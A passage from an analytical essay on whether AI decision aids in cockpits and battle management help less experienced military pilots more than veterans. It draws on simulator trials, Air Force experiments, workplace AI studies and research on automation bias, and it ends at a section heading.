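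Tim Grayson, who then ran the DARPA office responsible for the trials, had a similar aim. In Aviation Week's *DARPA*, he quotes a former Air Force commander who wanted to spend less time "training fingers" and more "training brains". Current prototypes are more modest than Bassler's proposal. For example, an AI "copilot" that Stanford (2026) developed with the Air Force Test Pilot School quickly finds relevant information for a pilot in an emergency.

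### A shortage of experienced pilots

The United States Air Force has a practical reason to want software that could make up for missing experience. In September 2026 it was short of about 2,400 pilots, according to Ryan (2026), in *Air Force*, a report for the aviation site AVweb. It is graduating more pilots, which Stassis (2026), in *Air Force on track to graduate 1,500 new pilots this fiscal year*, attributes to a reformed course that starts students at civilian flying schools. But Lieutenant General Clark Quinn, the head of Air Force training, expects the shortage to last another 15 or 20 years. Much of it is in staff jobs that require pilots well into their careers, so new graduates will need years of service before they can fill them.

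A decision aid in a fighter can't do a staff job at headquarters, so the figure of 2,407 overstates the problem that such an aid might solve. The shortage in fighter squadrons is more relevant. Niles, in *Fighter Pilot Shortage Threatening Readiness*, summarises a Mitchell Institute study that put the total shortage in 2024 at 1,850 pilots, including 1,142 fighter pilots. The study also found that experienced pilots survive combat more often, get better results and pass some of these benefits on to their wingmen. If that is right, a formation without an experienced leader loses that pilot's ability, and its other pilots also do less well.

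New graduates may even add to the strain at first, because squadrons need experienced instructors to develop them. RAND's *Retaining U.S. Air Force Combat Aviation Experience* (2026), a dissertation, traces the shortage partly to the difficulty of keeping instructors. Using interviews and a simulation of how pilots move through fighter units, it finds that special career paths for instructors would raise experience levels modestly. They would do little in the near term to help squadrons develop more newcomers, because there are too few fighters.

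Pilots also need to fly to gain experience. John Venable, a researcher at the Mitchell Institute, estimates that American fighter pilots who are not deployed now fly about once a month, according to Military Times' *Air Force fighter pilots fall below sortie minimum* (2026). They need nine or ten flights a month to count as ready for combat. The last official figure, for fiscal 2023, was about five and a half flights a month. The Air Force no longer publishes the number, so Venable based his estimate on conversations with commanders and pilots, which makes it much less certain than the official figure.

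In *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Fighter Pilot Training*, Tremblay-Verreault (2024), a Royal Canadian Air Force officer, describes a related problem in his service. Airlines hire away the experienced instructors, less experienced ones replace them, and their students leave training less proficient. Some of those students later become instructors themselves, and the decline continues with the next class.

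### The argument in steps

Several people have made parts of the argument that decision aids narrow the performance gap between less and more experienced aviators, which may be called the experience-equalisation argument. Bassler comes closest to making all of it. He writes that pilots will have to learn to command larger groups "at a much earlier stage in a human pilot's career", and that flying the aircraft will take less specialised training. However, he presents earlier command partly as something pilots will need training for because of the technology, and he does not claim that a junior pilot with a virtual second-seater would perform like a senior one.

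Penney asks on the podcast whether AI could produce "a more lethal war fighter faster and with fewer sorties", but doesn't answer the question. Tremblay-Verreault is more confident that AI can reverse the loss of experience in Canada. Both are thinking largely of training. Tremblay-Verreault's main example is an automatic coach that scores a student's manoeuvres in a simulator and suggests corrections. If such a coach works, the student keeps the skill without the software, whereas a decision aid in combat helps only while it is running.

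None of them states the whole argument for decision aids. The following premises are a reconstruction from their partial claims:

1. Much of a senior aviator's advantage consists of having the right information and recognising patterns in it.
2. Software can supply the information and recognise the patterns in time for the pilot to act.
3. Junior pilots will use the software's help well.
4. Therefore the gap between junior and senior pilots narrows.

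The argument is missing a premise, which is that the software helps junior pilots more than senior ones. If it improved everyone's performance equally, the gap would stay the same. A supporter can reply that senior pilots will probably gain less, because they already know much of what the aid would tell them and have fewer mistakes to correct. This is plausible for simple advice, but a complicated aid may benefit the people who understand it best.

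### Which parts of experience an aid can pass on

The first premise covers only some of a senior pilot's abilities. Of the four that make up experience, software can most clearly perform practised control of the aircraft, but it cannot pass that skill on. An autopilot holds altitude without making the pilot any better at holding it. Bassler's second-seater would make a beginner's clumsy handling matter less, and he expects air forces to select pilots less for quick reactions and more for their ability to combine information and set priorities. But senior pilots are also better at setting priorities, so automating the flying removes one of their advantages and makes another more important.

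An AI aid can help most with situation awareness, especially the first of Endsley's three levels, perceiving what is there. Fox News describes a test scenario in which pilots asked an AI system called Starsage for a threat assessment. Starsage answered with a "picture call", a summary of the enemy's formations that an air battle manager would normally give by radio. It reported a single group of five aircraft. Such a call would help a new wingman who had lost track of the enemy more than a flight lead who had already counted them. This one example does not show how often the system is right.

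Understanding the picture and foreseeing what comes next are harder to automate. Software can predict when the fighters will run out of fuel, because fuel consumption follows known rules. It has more trouble judging whether the five aircraft are about to attack or are trying to draw the defenders away from a tanker, because the enemy is trying to hide its intentions.

Software can also supply some of the judgement that comes from remembered cases, because it can compare a radar track with far more recordings than a pilot could collect in a career. But Sweeney cites four military officers who argue that people and machines both get worse at making sense of a situation as it becomes more complex, and that machines get worse faster. The officers don't define complexity precisely, so their claim is better read as informed opinion than as a measured limit. In 2020, Grayson thought machines were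 still a long way from intuitive decision-making, but air-combat AI has progressed considerably since then.

Even correct advice may pass on only part of an expert's judgement. When Klein's fire commanders recognised a familiar kind of fire, they knew what to expect next, so they noticed when they had misread it. A pilot who sees the label "hostile" on a display isn't told what to expect. Designers could add this information so that a novice can make the check an expert would make unprompted. For example, the display could show that a hostile fighter should turn towards the formation within 20 seconds, and that the pilot should reconsider the label if it doesn't.

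Pilots get their authority from commanders. In *Top air force officials ponder new leadership styles as AI takes root*, Gosselin-Malo (2023) reports that Australian Air Vice-Marshal Glen Braz wanted commanders to delegate more decisions because AI has made war faster and units may lose contact with headquarters. A squadron commander might let a wingman with a good AI aid lead a pair sooner than one without it. That would still be the commander's decision, and it would require evidence that the wingman could manage if the aid stopped working.

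### A worked example

Suppose a pilot must decide whether a radar contact is hostile. The pilot makes a first judgment, then sees an AI aid's answer and either keeps that judgment or changes it. Let *p* be the chance that the pilot's first judgment is right and *a* the chance that the aid is right. Let *c* be the chance that a pilot who is wrong at first accepts correct advice, and *e* the chance that a pilot who is right at first accepts wrong advice. Assume that the pilot and the aid make mistakes independently.

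The final decision can then be right in three ways. Both may be right from the start, which has a probability of *pa*. The pilot may be wrong, the aid right and the pilot persuaded, with a probability of (1 − *p*)*ac*. Or the pilot may be right, the aid wrong and the pilot unmoved, with a probability of *p*(1 − *a*)(1 − *e*). If both are wrong they agree, because there are only two answers, and the pilot has no reason to reconsider. The accuracy of the pilot with the aid is therefore:

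*pa* + (1 − *p*)*ac* + *p*(1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)

The following numbers are invented. A novice working alone is right 60 per cent of the time, accepts 80 per cent of the aid's correct advice after making a mistake, and gives up a right answer half the time when the aid is wrong (*p* = 0.6, *c* = 0.8, *e* = 0.5). An expert working alone is right 90 per cent of the time and is harder to persuade in both cases (*p* = 0.9, *c* = 0.6, *e* = 0.2). With an aid that is right 85 per cent of the time, the novice is right 82.7 per cent of the time (0.51 + 0.272 + 0.045 = 0.827).

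| Aid's accuracy | Novice | Expert | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.600 | 0.900 | 30.0 |
| 0.85 | 0.827 | 0.924 | 9.7 |
| 0.60 | 0.672 | 0.864 | 19.2 |
| 0.40 | 0.548 | 0.816 | 26.8 |

An aid with an accuracy of 0.85 helps both pilots and shrinks the gap between them from 30 points to about 10, in line with the equalisation argument. At an accuracy of 0.4, both do worse than they would alone, and the gap widens again to about 27 points. That accuracy is worse than a coin toss. Jamming that only hid the contact might reduce the aid to guessing, so 0.4 implies something worse, such as an enemy feeding the aid false information.

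At 0.6 the gap also narrows, by almost 11 points, but partly because the expert gets worse. An air force that measured only the gap would count this as a success. An aid changes a pilot's accuracy by (1 − *p*)*ac* − *p*(1 − *a*)*e*, the mistakes it corrects minus the mistakes it causes. The expert is usually right without the aid, so it has few mistakes to correct and many chances to cause them. On these numbers, an aid helps the novice if it is right more than about 48 per cent of the time, but it helps the expert only if it is right more than 75 per cent of the time.

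The good aid alone is also right more often than the novice using it (0.85 against 0.827), so a supporter of replacement could fairly ask why the novice should make this one choice at all. The expert is worth keeping because the expert and the aid together are more accurate than either alone. Even the novice is a useful safeguard when the enemy deceives the aid, with an accuracy of 0.548 against the aid's 0.4.

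Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in a real cockpit, because the pilot and the software often rely on the same sensors, so a decoy that fools one may fool the other. If the 0.85 aid's mistakes overlap as much as possible with each pilot's own, the novice's accuracy with the aid falls only slightly, to 0.80, but the expert's falls to 0.89, just below what the expert achieves alone.

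### What the argument needs to be true

First, the aid must be reliable in the conditions that pilots will meet in war. Suppose it is right 85 per cent of the time on most missions, but only 40 per cent of the time on missions where the enemy deceives it. Averaged over all missions, the novice benefits unless the enemy deceives the aid on more than about 81 per cent of them, whereas the expert starts to lose at about 22 per cent. These averages support giving the aid to novices, but they count every decision equally, and an enemy who can choose when to deceive the aid will choose the missions that matter most.

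Pilots must also judge its advice well. If the novice in the example resisted wrong advice as firmly as the expert does, with *e* at 0.2 instead of 0.5, accuracy would rise from 0.827 to 0.854 with the good aid and from 0.548 to 0.656 with the deceived aid. The latter is better than the novice does alone. The third premise is therefore the most doubtful. To reject bad advice without also rejecting good advice, a pilot needs some independent sense of what is happening, and that sense is a large part of the experience the aid is supposed to replace.

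Finally, pilots must keep enough skill to manage when the aid fails. Suppose the novice comes to rely on the good aid and their unaided accuracy slips from 0.6 to 0.5. With the aid working, accuracy falls by only about two and a half points, to 0.80, which a squadron might not notice. If the aid then stopped working, the novice would do no better than guessing.

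## Do decision aids help less experienced pilots most?

That example used invented numbers. To get real ones, researchers would have to give junior and senior pilots the same aid and compare how much each group improved. Nobody appears to have published such a test with military pilots. The closest studies examine related questions, such as whether an aid helps pilots who are already skilled, or whether software can plan an attack faster than staff can.

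### A Learjet with an AI assistant

The trial of an AI copilot from Stanford and the Air Force Test Pilot School comes closest to a direct test, because military pilots used the copilot in flight. Twenty-four pilots from the school flew a Learjet 25, a small business jet, through two emergency scenarios, once without the copilot and once with it. According to Beach, in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*, the team wanted to measure the pilots' workload, their decisions and their ability to diagnose ambiguous failures. A warning light, for example, may have several possible causes, each with its own checklist.

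The assistant runs on an iPad and uses retrieval-augmented generation, which combines a search engine with a large language model (software trained on vast amounts of text to write answers in ordinary language). *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in a related tool from the same laboratory. Before the flight, a program converts the manuals into text and cuts it into short, overlapping passages. A second program gives each passage a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the pilot asks a question or a warning sounds, the software converts the question or warning into a list of numbers too. It then finds the ten passages with the closest lists and sends them, along with the current flight data, to the language model, which writes a short answer.

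Beach likens the assistant to an advanced "Ctrl + F" search. It can match a pilot's "smoke behind the panel" to a section headed "electrical fire", which an ordinary word search would miss. The retrieved text also makes the language model less likely to invent an answer. The assistant can still give a wrong answer if the search returns a related procedure instead of the right one, or if the model omits a step when summarising.

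The researchers were still analysing the results in January 2026 and planned to publish a paper, which does not seem to have appeared by October. Mykel Kochenderfer, who leads the laboratory, calls such systems "a very promising way to enhance safety" in Muntean's *AI is learning to fly airplanes*, but this is a developer's opinion, not a trial result. He added that the industry has a long way to go before the technology is robust enough for pilots to accept it.

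Even a clear benefit in the Learjet would not show that novices gain more, because the school takes pilots with years of flying experience and the trial had no junior group. Novices might gain more because they take longer to find the right page. But the assistant can search only for what the pilot describes, and a novice may describe the wrong symptom. Captain Jorge Cervantes, a student on the test team, said the flights taught him which information pilots trusted and what follow-up questions they asked under pressure. Both probably depend on experience. A finding of no benefit would also be hard to interpret, because skilled pilots may have handled the scenarios well without help.

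A pilot with a thousand hours in fighters may know little about a Learjet's electrical system. If the assistant helped, the trial would still suggest something narrower, that it can supply knowledge of a particular aircraft to someone who already knows how to fly.

European researchers are running similar trials, mainly for airliners with fewer pilots. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes crewed flights with simulated emergencies. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes a simulator study that recorded where pilots looked, what they decided and how much they trusted the assistant. The results of that study are still to come.

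### Emergencies in a simulator

LeRAAT is an advisory tool for a simulated Airbus A320neo. Schlichting and colleagues showed it to three professional pilots in two scenarios. In the first, the fuel in the two wing tanks became unbalanced on a flight from Miami to San Francisco. The tool identified a possible leak and ranked nearby airports by runway length, weather and distance. In the second, two hydraulic pumps failed during an approach to Seattle in bad weather, and the tool advised the pilot to land because more systems might fail if the flight continued.

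All three pilots liked the ranked list of airports. Those who followed the tool's advice resolved the situation faster than those who didn't, but three pilots are too few to support a conclusion, and Schlichting and colleagues do not treat speed as a measure of success. They expect language models to be most useful in general aviation (private and other non-airline flying), where pilots usually have less training. This is still only a prediction, but it applies to civilian flying the argument that AI can narrow the gap between less and more experienced pilots.

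Arnold, Robertson and colleagues ran a stronger test in *A Pilot Study*. They put 23 volunteer pilots, from beginners to holders of airline licences, into a simulator that recreated fatal accidents at a mountain airport in Colorado. Some pilots had LISA, a program that compared the state of the aircraft with past accident reports and gave short warnings unprompted. The others had a chatbot, built on a 2024 language model, that could search the aircraft's manuals and answered when asked. The pilots did not know which system was the new one.

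In the first scenario, the engine ran slightly below full power, and the only safe choice was to abandon the take-off. Every pilot with the chatbot took off and crashed, while 80 per cent of those with LISA avoided the accident. In the second, the engine worked normally, but hot, thin air made climbing difficult. All the pilots with LISA climbed to a safe height, compared with four of the 11 with the chatbot.

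These effects are large, and Arnold and colleagues found that neither flying experience nor age made a statistically significant difference to the results. That is weak evidence of equalisation, because the experiment could hardly have detected it. In the first scenario everyone with the chatbot failed, so there was no gap between junior and senior pilots to close. In the second everyone with LISA succeeded. With 23 pilots divided between two systems, only a very large difference between skill levels would have stood out from chance.

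The experiment also lacked a group with no aid. Nine of the 11 pilots given the chatbot ignored it in the second scenario, and no more than four of those nine reached a safe height, which gives a rough idea of how unaided pilots would have done. The two who consulted it got wrong advice about the flaps, which contributed to their crashes. LISA drew on accidents much like the ones in the test, so its success shows the value of a timely warning when the designers have foreseen the danger. In those conditions, an aid may help pilots at every level of experience, because experts can miss an unfamiliar danger as easily as novices.

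### Software alone with a checklist to complete

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can carry out emergency procedures with no human involved. Its 73 simulated tasks are based on the handbooks of two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. The model reads instruments and sets switches while an imaginary second pilot flies. It passes a task only if it reaches every required final state without breaking a safety rule. For example, it fails if it lets outside air into the cabin before an electrical fire is out, even if it later corrects the mistake.

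Each of 12 models attempted every task three times. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 72.6 per cent of its attempts and passed all three on 53.4 per cent of the tasks. If its failures had been random and equally likely on every task, it would have passed all three attempts on only about 38 per cent of them (0.726³). Its failures were therefore concentrated in particular tasks, which is somewhat reassuring because testers could identify those tasks and stop an assistant from advising on them.

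Across all 12 models, two-thirds of the failed attempts achieved the critical outcomes but omitted some other required step. For ten of the models, more than half of the omitted steps were ones they had completed in another attempt at the same task. Human crews guard against such lapses by reading the checklist aloud and confirming each item.

Other errors came from applying general knowledge to an aircraft it didn't fit. While restoring power after a simulated electrical fire, one model left the Cessna's standby battery off on the grounds that the fire procedure required it, contrary to the handbook. Yuan and colleagues found several such mistakes for which different models gave the same plausible reason. On the 20 tasks where these shared mistakes arose, even GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 40 per cent of its attempts, against 80 per cent on comparison tasks.

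Decision aids are less likely to narrow the gap between new and experienced pilots if they give plausible advice that is meant for another aircraft type. An instructor who has flown the aircraft for years may notice the mistake, but a new pilot, who like the aid relies on general knowledge, is less likely to.

However, the benchmark probably understates what a cockpit assistant could do, because the models had no emergency checklist to consult. The Stanford assistant searches such checklists. Retrieval should reduce aircraft-specific errors, although Arnold and colleagues' chatbot had the right manual and still gave the wrong flap setting. Retrieval helps less with omitted steps, since a model can leave out a step from a page it has just retrieved.

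### Faster plans for battle managers

Air battle managers have tested AI more often than pilots have, and the Air Force has published figures comparing the software with people. The main series of tests is DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies and an in-house Air Force team quickly build planning tools, and military operators try them on simulated problems in Las Vegas.

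The figures below for the first two experiments come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Those for the third come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account.

| Experiment | Software | People using their usual methods |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, summer 2025 | "Seven-fold" faster, with no more mistakes | Comparison group |
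| DASH 2, 2025 | Ten plans in about eight seconds | Three plans in about 16 minutes |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plans in under a minute, 97% of them workable for the best tool | Plans in about 19 minutes, 48% of them workable |

In DASH 2, the software had to match weapons to targets, and it produced plans about 400 times as fast as people did. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, about as accurately as people did. A few days later, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with the enthusiasm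 of the press release. Both accounts could be true if the people also produced many flawed plans.

Software that writes plans quickly saves less time when someone has to check them. If a battle manager needs one minute to check a plan, ten plans take ten minutes, which uses up much of the time saved. A manager can stop at the first good plan, but has to be able to recognise it. As Breaking Defense points out, a subtle error takes more expertise to correct than a blatant one. A junior officer, who finds writing plans slow, can leave that to the software but still has to judge the results, which a senior officer does better.

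DASH 3 produced the most striking comparison, 97 per cent against 48, but it set the best of several tools against the people as a group. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, listed further reservations in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave participants problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified stand-ins for the real data, and staff added the effects of weather by hand. The company behind the winning tool had also reformatted the whole briefing package so its software could read it.

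People and software both received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and Ohlund explains the result by saying that under pressure the people forgot or misremembered details that the best tools retained. An aid that retains the details of a briefing would help anyone facing an unfamiliar problem. The published results do not divide people by experience, so it is unclear whether such an aid would help the two-year airman more than a veteran.

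The tools also handled only one of 13 steps in making an executable plan, and Ohlund said that none was ready for operational use. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the plans as "80% solutions" and a good starting point, so someone still has to know how to complete them.

The Air Force continued the experiments in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that the service observed faster decisions and better teaming in a related experiment called MASH. In the latest DASH, a Space Force officer led a crew that included Air Force battle managers (Executive Gov, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). Elizabeth Frost, who led the event for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that operators in both services face the same data overload and that a well-designed team can free some of their attention.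 These claims about averages and potential do not show whose performance improved most.

### AI advice in real cockpits

In August 2025, pilots of F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s took directions from Starsage, the system that gave the "picture call" of five enemy aircraft. According to Autonomy Global's *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking test*, pilots checked in by radio, and Starsage compared their reports with the day's orders and announced that enough aircraft were airborne to begin the mission. Its sensor feed was simulated, a human battle manager monitored every scenario, and pilots could ask to speak to a person.

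Shubhi Mishra, who heads Starsage's maker, Raft, said the system cuts decision time from minutes to seconds and improves accuracy. She said a human battle manager serves several pilots at once, whereas each pilot can have a Starsage agent. This might matter a good deal to a new wingman, who could ask a basic question without taking up a busy officer's time. But Raft gave no error rates, and the test did not compare junior and senior pilots.

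Mishra also claimed that the technology would have prevented the collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington in January 2025. Investigators found that the helicopter's crew never heard an instruction to pass behind the airliner, because another transmission blocked it. Better software for controllers would not have helped if its warning had used the same blocked radio channel.

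In May 2026, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee about an AI tool his staff built at the start of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Intelligence on Iranian threats often arrived as Top Secret material, which most crews could not receive. According to *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026), people had needed 20 to 30 minutes to convert such intelligence and get it to a crew. Conley said that AI "bots" now do both in two or three seconds, at the lower Secret level and under human supervision.

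If those times are right, the information arrives 400 to 900 times as fast, and a crew can turn away from a missile battery that it would otherwise have flown past. Conley said his command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in 60 days, but he did not present the data. To count aircraft saved, analysts have to estimate how many Iran would have shot down without the warnings, which depends on what the crews would otherwise have known and done.

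The tool helps with the first level of situation awareness, perceiving what is there. A warning that no crew could have had from its own sensors is as new to a senior crew as to a junior one. It may therefore save both without narrowing the gap between them, and may even widen it if the senior crew makes better use of the extra minutes.

### Who gains from AI at work

Economists have studied who gains most from AI assistance much more closely than air forces have. The best-known result comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2023, final version 2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as a software company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies during online chats. With it, agents resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced improved by roughly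 a third, while the best became at most slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. The economists' explanation is that the software had learned from past conversations which replies worked, so it passed the best agents' habits to newcomers. Advocates want something similar for pilots. When the system went down, agents who had used it still worked faster than before it was introduced, which suggests that they had learned from it.

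Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On a set of creative and analytical tasks, consultants who had initially scored below average improved by 43 per cent with AI, and those above average by 17 per cent. The researchers also designed a task that looked suitable for AI but wasn't. The answer lay in interview notes that contradicted the impression given by a spreadsheet. About 84 per cent of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those with it.

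A third study from those years found that AI widened the gap between stronger and weaker performers. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan small-business owners an AI mentor on WhatsApp, also based on GPT-4. Among 640 entrepreneurs, the average effect on business performance was close to zero. Those who had already been doing well improved by 15 to 20 per cent, depending on the version of the paper, and those who had been doing badly ended up 8 to 10 per cent worse. An early analysis of the messages suggested that the weaker entrepreneurs had asked for help with harder problems.

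All three studies used language models that are now old, and later research has examined programmers. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues (2025) combined experiments with 4,867 developers at three companies and found that a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about 26 per cent. Less experienced developers gained more. That year METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI, tested 16 veteran programmers on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR's follow-up in 2026 suggested that newer tools do save such programmers time, but the estimate was unreliable because many programmers refused to do tasks without AI.

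The studies differ in many ways, but whether the aid supplies an expert's choice or leaves the choice to the user seems to explain a good part of the pattern. A support agent receives a suggested reply to the question on the screen and can send it almost unchanged, whereas a Kenyan shopkeeper receives a range of advice and has to decide which of it suits the shop.

On that reading, a cockpit aid that warns a new pilot of low engine power should narrow the gap between new and experienced pilots, as LISA might have done. An aid that offers ten attack plans should favour the pilot who can tell which will work. This is a hypothesis drawn from civilian jobs, and the design of a particular aid could easily make it wrong.

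### What combat changes

An enemy can study a decision aid, learn which radar signals it misreads, and produce them on purpose, whereas a difficult customer does not usually study the support software in order to defeat it. The task on which AI misled the consultants had to be carefully designed, and in war the other side employs people to design such tasks. In the illustrative calculation, a novice using an aid that the enemy had deceived did worse than a novice with no aid.

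Pilots also have less time than support agents. A support agent can reject a suggested reply and write another while the customer waits, but a pilot with a missile five seconds away can only follow the advice or ignore it, with no time to examine it. This may favour novices when the advice is right, because experts have no time to improve on it. The aid must also answer in time, so a language model that searches ten passages of a manual before it writes is better suited to problems that develop slowly, such as a minor fuel leak, than to a missile attack.

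Customer support also produces a great many similar cases with known outcomes, so software could learn from them what good agents do. Air combat between modern fighters is rare, and an air force that has fought one enemy may have no recordings of the next. It can record exercises instead, but then the aid learns how friendly pilots imitate an enemy. Feedback is also poor. When the aid tells a pilot to avoid a contact, nobody may ever learn whether it was dangerous, so the aid and the pilot can keep avoiding harmless contacts for years.

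Not all of these differences weaken the argument. Much of a military pilot's work involves no enemy, and a generator fails the same way in peace and war. The workplace results probably transfer best to handling emergencies, fuel, weather and navigation, where experience consists largely of knowing many regular cases, and worst to guessing what an opponent intends.

### The missing experiment

A proper test would cross experience with assistance. Newly qualified wingmen and experienced instructors would fly the same simulated missions with and without the aid. Let *J*₀ and *J*₁ be the junior pilots' rates of correct decisions without and with it, and *S*₀ and *S*₁ the senior pilots' rates. The equalisation argument predicts that

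(*J*₁ − *J*₀) − (*S*₁ − *S*₀) > 0

To show that a decision aid helps less experienced pilots most, researchers would have to find that junior pilots improve more with it than senior pilots do. They would also have to report all four rates, for each group with and without the aid, to show whether the gap narrowed only because the senior pilots got worse.

Such a difference between differences is hard to measure. Suppose *n* pilots are split equally among the four combinations and each makes one decision, right or wrong. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the result, can be as large as 2/√*n*. With 24 pilots, the number in the Learjet trial, this maximum is 41 percentage points. The researchers would need nearly 800 pilots to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20-point narrowing of the gap at the usual level of significance.

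No air force will lend 800 pilots for a study, but a few dozen might be enough if each one judged 40 radar contacts in a simulator, half with the aid and half without. The order would have to vary from pilot to pilot, so that improvement from practice was not mistaken for a benefit of the aid.

The test must also include more than one kind of aid failure, such as missing a contact, labelling one wrongly or stopping work in the middle of a fight. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions. When the aid gave wrong advice, pilots who had it did worse than pilots without an aid. Each group had only nine pilots, too few to divide again by experience.

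If the aid fails too often during the test, pilots learn to distrust it, and the test no longer resembles service with a system that usually works. But if one aided decision in ten goes wrong, 20 decisions include only two failures, which leaves the least data on the most important question, how pilots perform when the aid is wrong. Researchers could collect more data by running more sessions over several weeks, which would also give the pilots time to form the habits they would have in a squadron. In some of the missions, experienced pilots who know the aid's weaknesses should fly the enemy aircraft and try to exploit those weaknesses.

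The Air Force could begin to answer this question without new flights. In DASH 2, its human-performance specialists recorded the results and workload of crews working with and without the tools. Sorting those records by years of service would give a rough first estimate of how the benefit to battle managers varies with experience. The Learjet data could also be sorted by each pilot's flying hours, although with only 24 skilled pilots the margin of error would be wide.

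## Can a pilot catch the machine's mistakes?

A pilot who relies too heavily on a decision aid can make two kinds of error, which psychologists call errors of commission and omission. In an error of commission, the pilot follows wrong advice that other evidence contradicts, for example by turning hard towards a hillside on a false missile warning when the instruments show no launch. In an error of omission, the pilot misses a problem because the aid failed to report it, for example by flying on past a visible smoke trail because no alarm has sounded.

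Time pressure makes both errors more likely because checking takes time. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) draws on earlier research linking tight time limits to over-reliance. An aid's good record has a similar effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found more errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. To a pilot who has checked an aid 500 times and found nothing wrong, another check feels like wasted effort.

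A more accurate aid can be safer even if pilots check it less. Suppose an aid is wrong in ten cases out of 1,000 and pilots catch eight of those mistakes, so two get through. Engineers then reduce the mistakes to one in 1,000 cases, and pilots, now less watchful, catch only a fifth of them, so an average of 0.8 get through. But if an enemy finds a way to make the aid wrong in 100 cases out of 1,000, the less watchful pilots will let 80 mistakes through, compared with 20 for the watchful pilots.

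### Students and airline pilots in the simulator

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied how often people make these errors. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes one experiment in which 80 students completed eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

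Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong directions on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
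| Aid silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6) | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" comes from subtracting the other results from the total.)

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its wrong directions. They still did better overall than those without it, because the aid was usually right. If they had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on about 20 per cent of events. That calculation counts every event equally, but in a real cockpit some events matter far more than others.

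On average, the students thought the aid announced 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. They still relied on it too much, so asking people how far they trust a machine is a poor way to find out whether they will check it. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Students have little flying experience and nothing at stake in a simulator. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues repeated the test in *Automation bias* with 25 professional airline pilots who flew aircraft with computerised displays. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of the automation failures, such as a new altitude that had not loaded correctly into the flight computer. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, although the other engine instruments looked normal. Many later said they had seen other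 signs of a fire, which the simulator had never shown.

In some of these cases, the error did little harm. Shutting down an engine on weak evidence is defensible, because an airliner can fly on one engine and a pilot who ignores a real fire may lose the aircraft. The false memories are harder to excuse, because they suggest that the message affected how the pilots saw or remembered everything else. A pilot who remembers confirming a warning also has no reason to think anything went wrong.

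In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested how the form of advice affects the harm it does when it is wrong. This is the experiment in which wrong advice about icing left pilots worse off than no advice. Each pilot flew 20 approaches. One group had no aid, a second had a status display that described the icing, and a third had a command display that gave instructions. Both displays helped when they were right, but the command display did more harm when it was wrong. Mistakes also did more harm in unfamiliar icing conditions.

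Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can require opposite responses, so a pilot who follows a wrong command may make things worse. A status display leaves the choice of response to the pilot, who may notice that the aircraft's behavior doesn't match the display. This complicates the case for using aids to make up for missing experience, because the economic studies suggested that novices gain most when software supplies the expert's choice, as a command display does.

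### Does experience protect?

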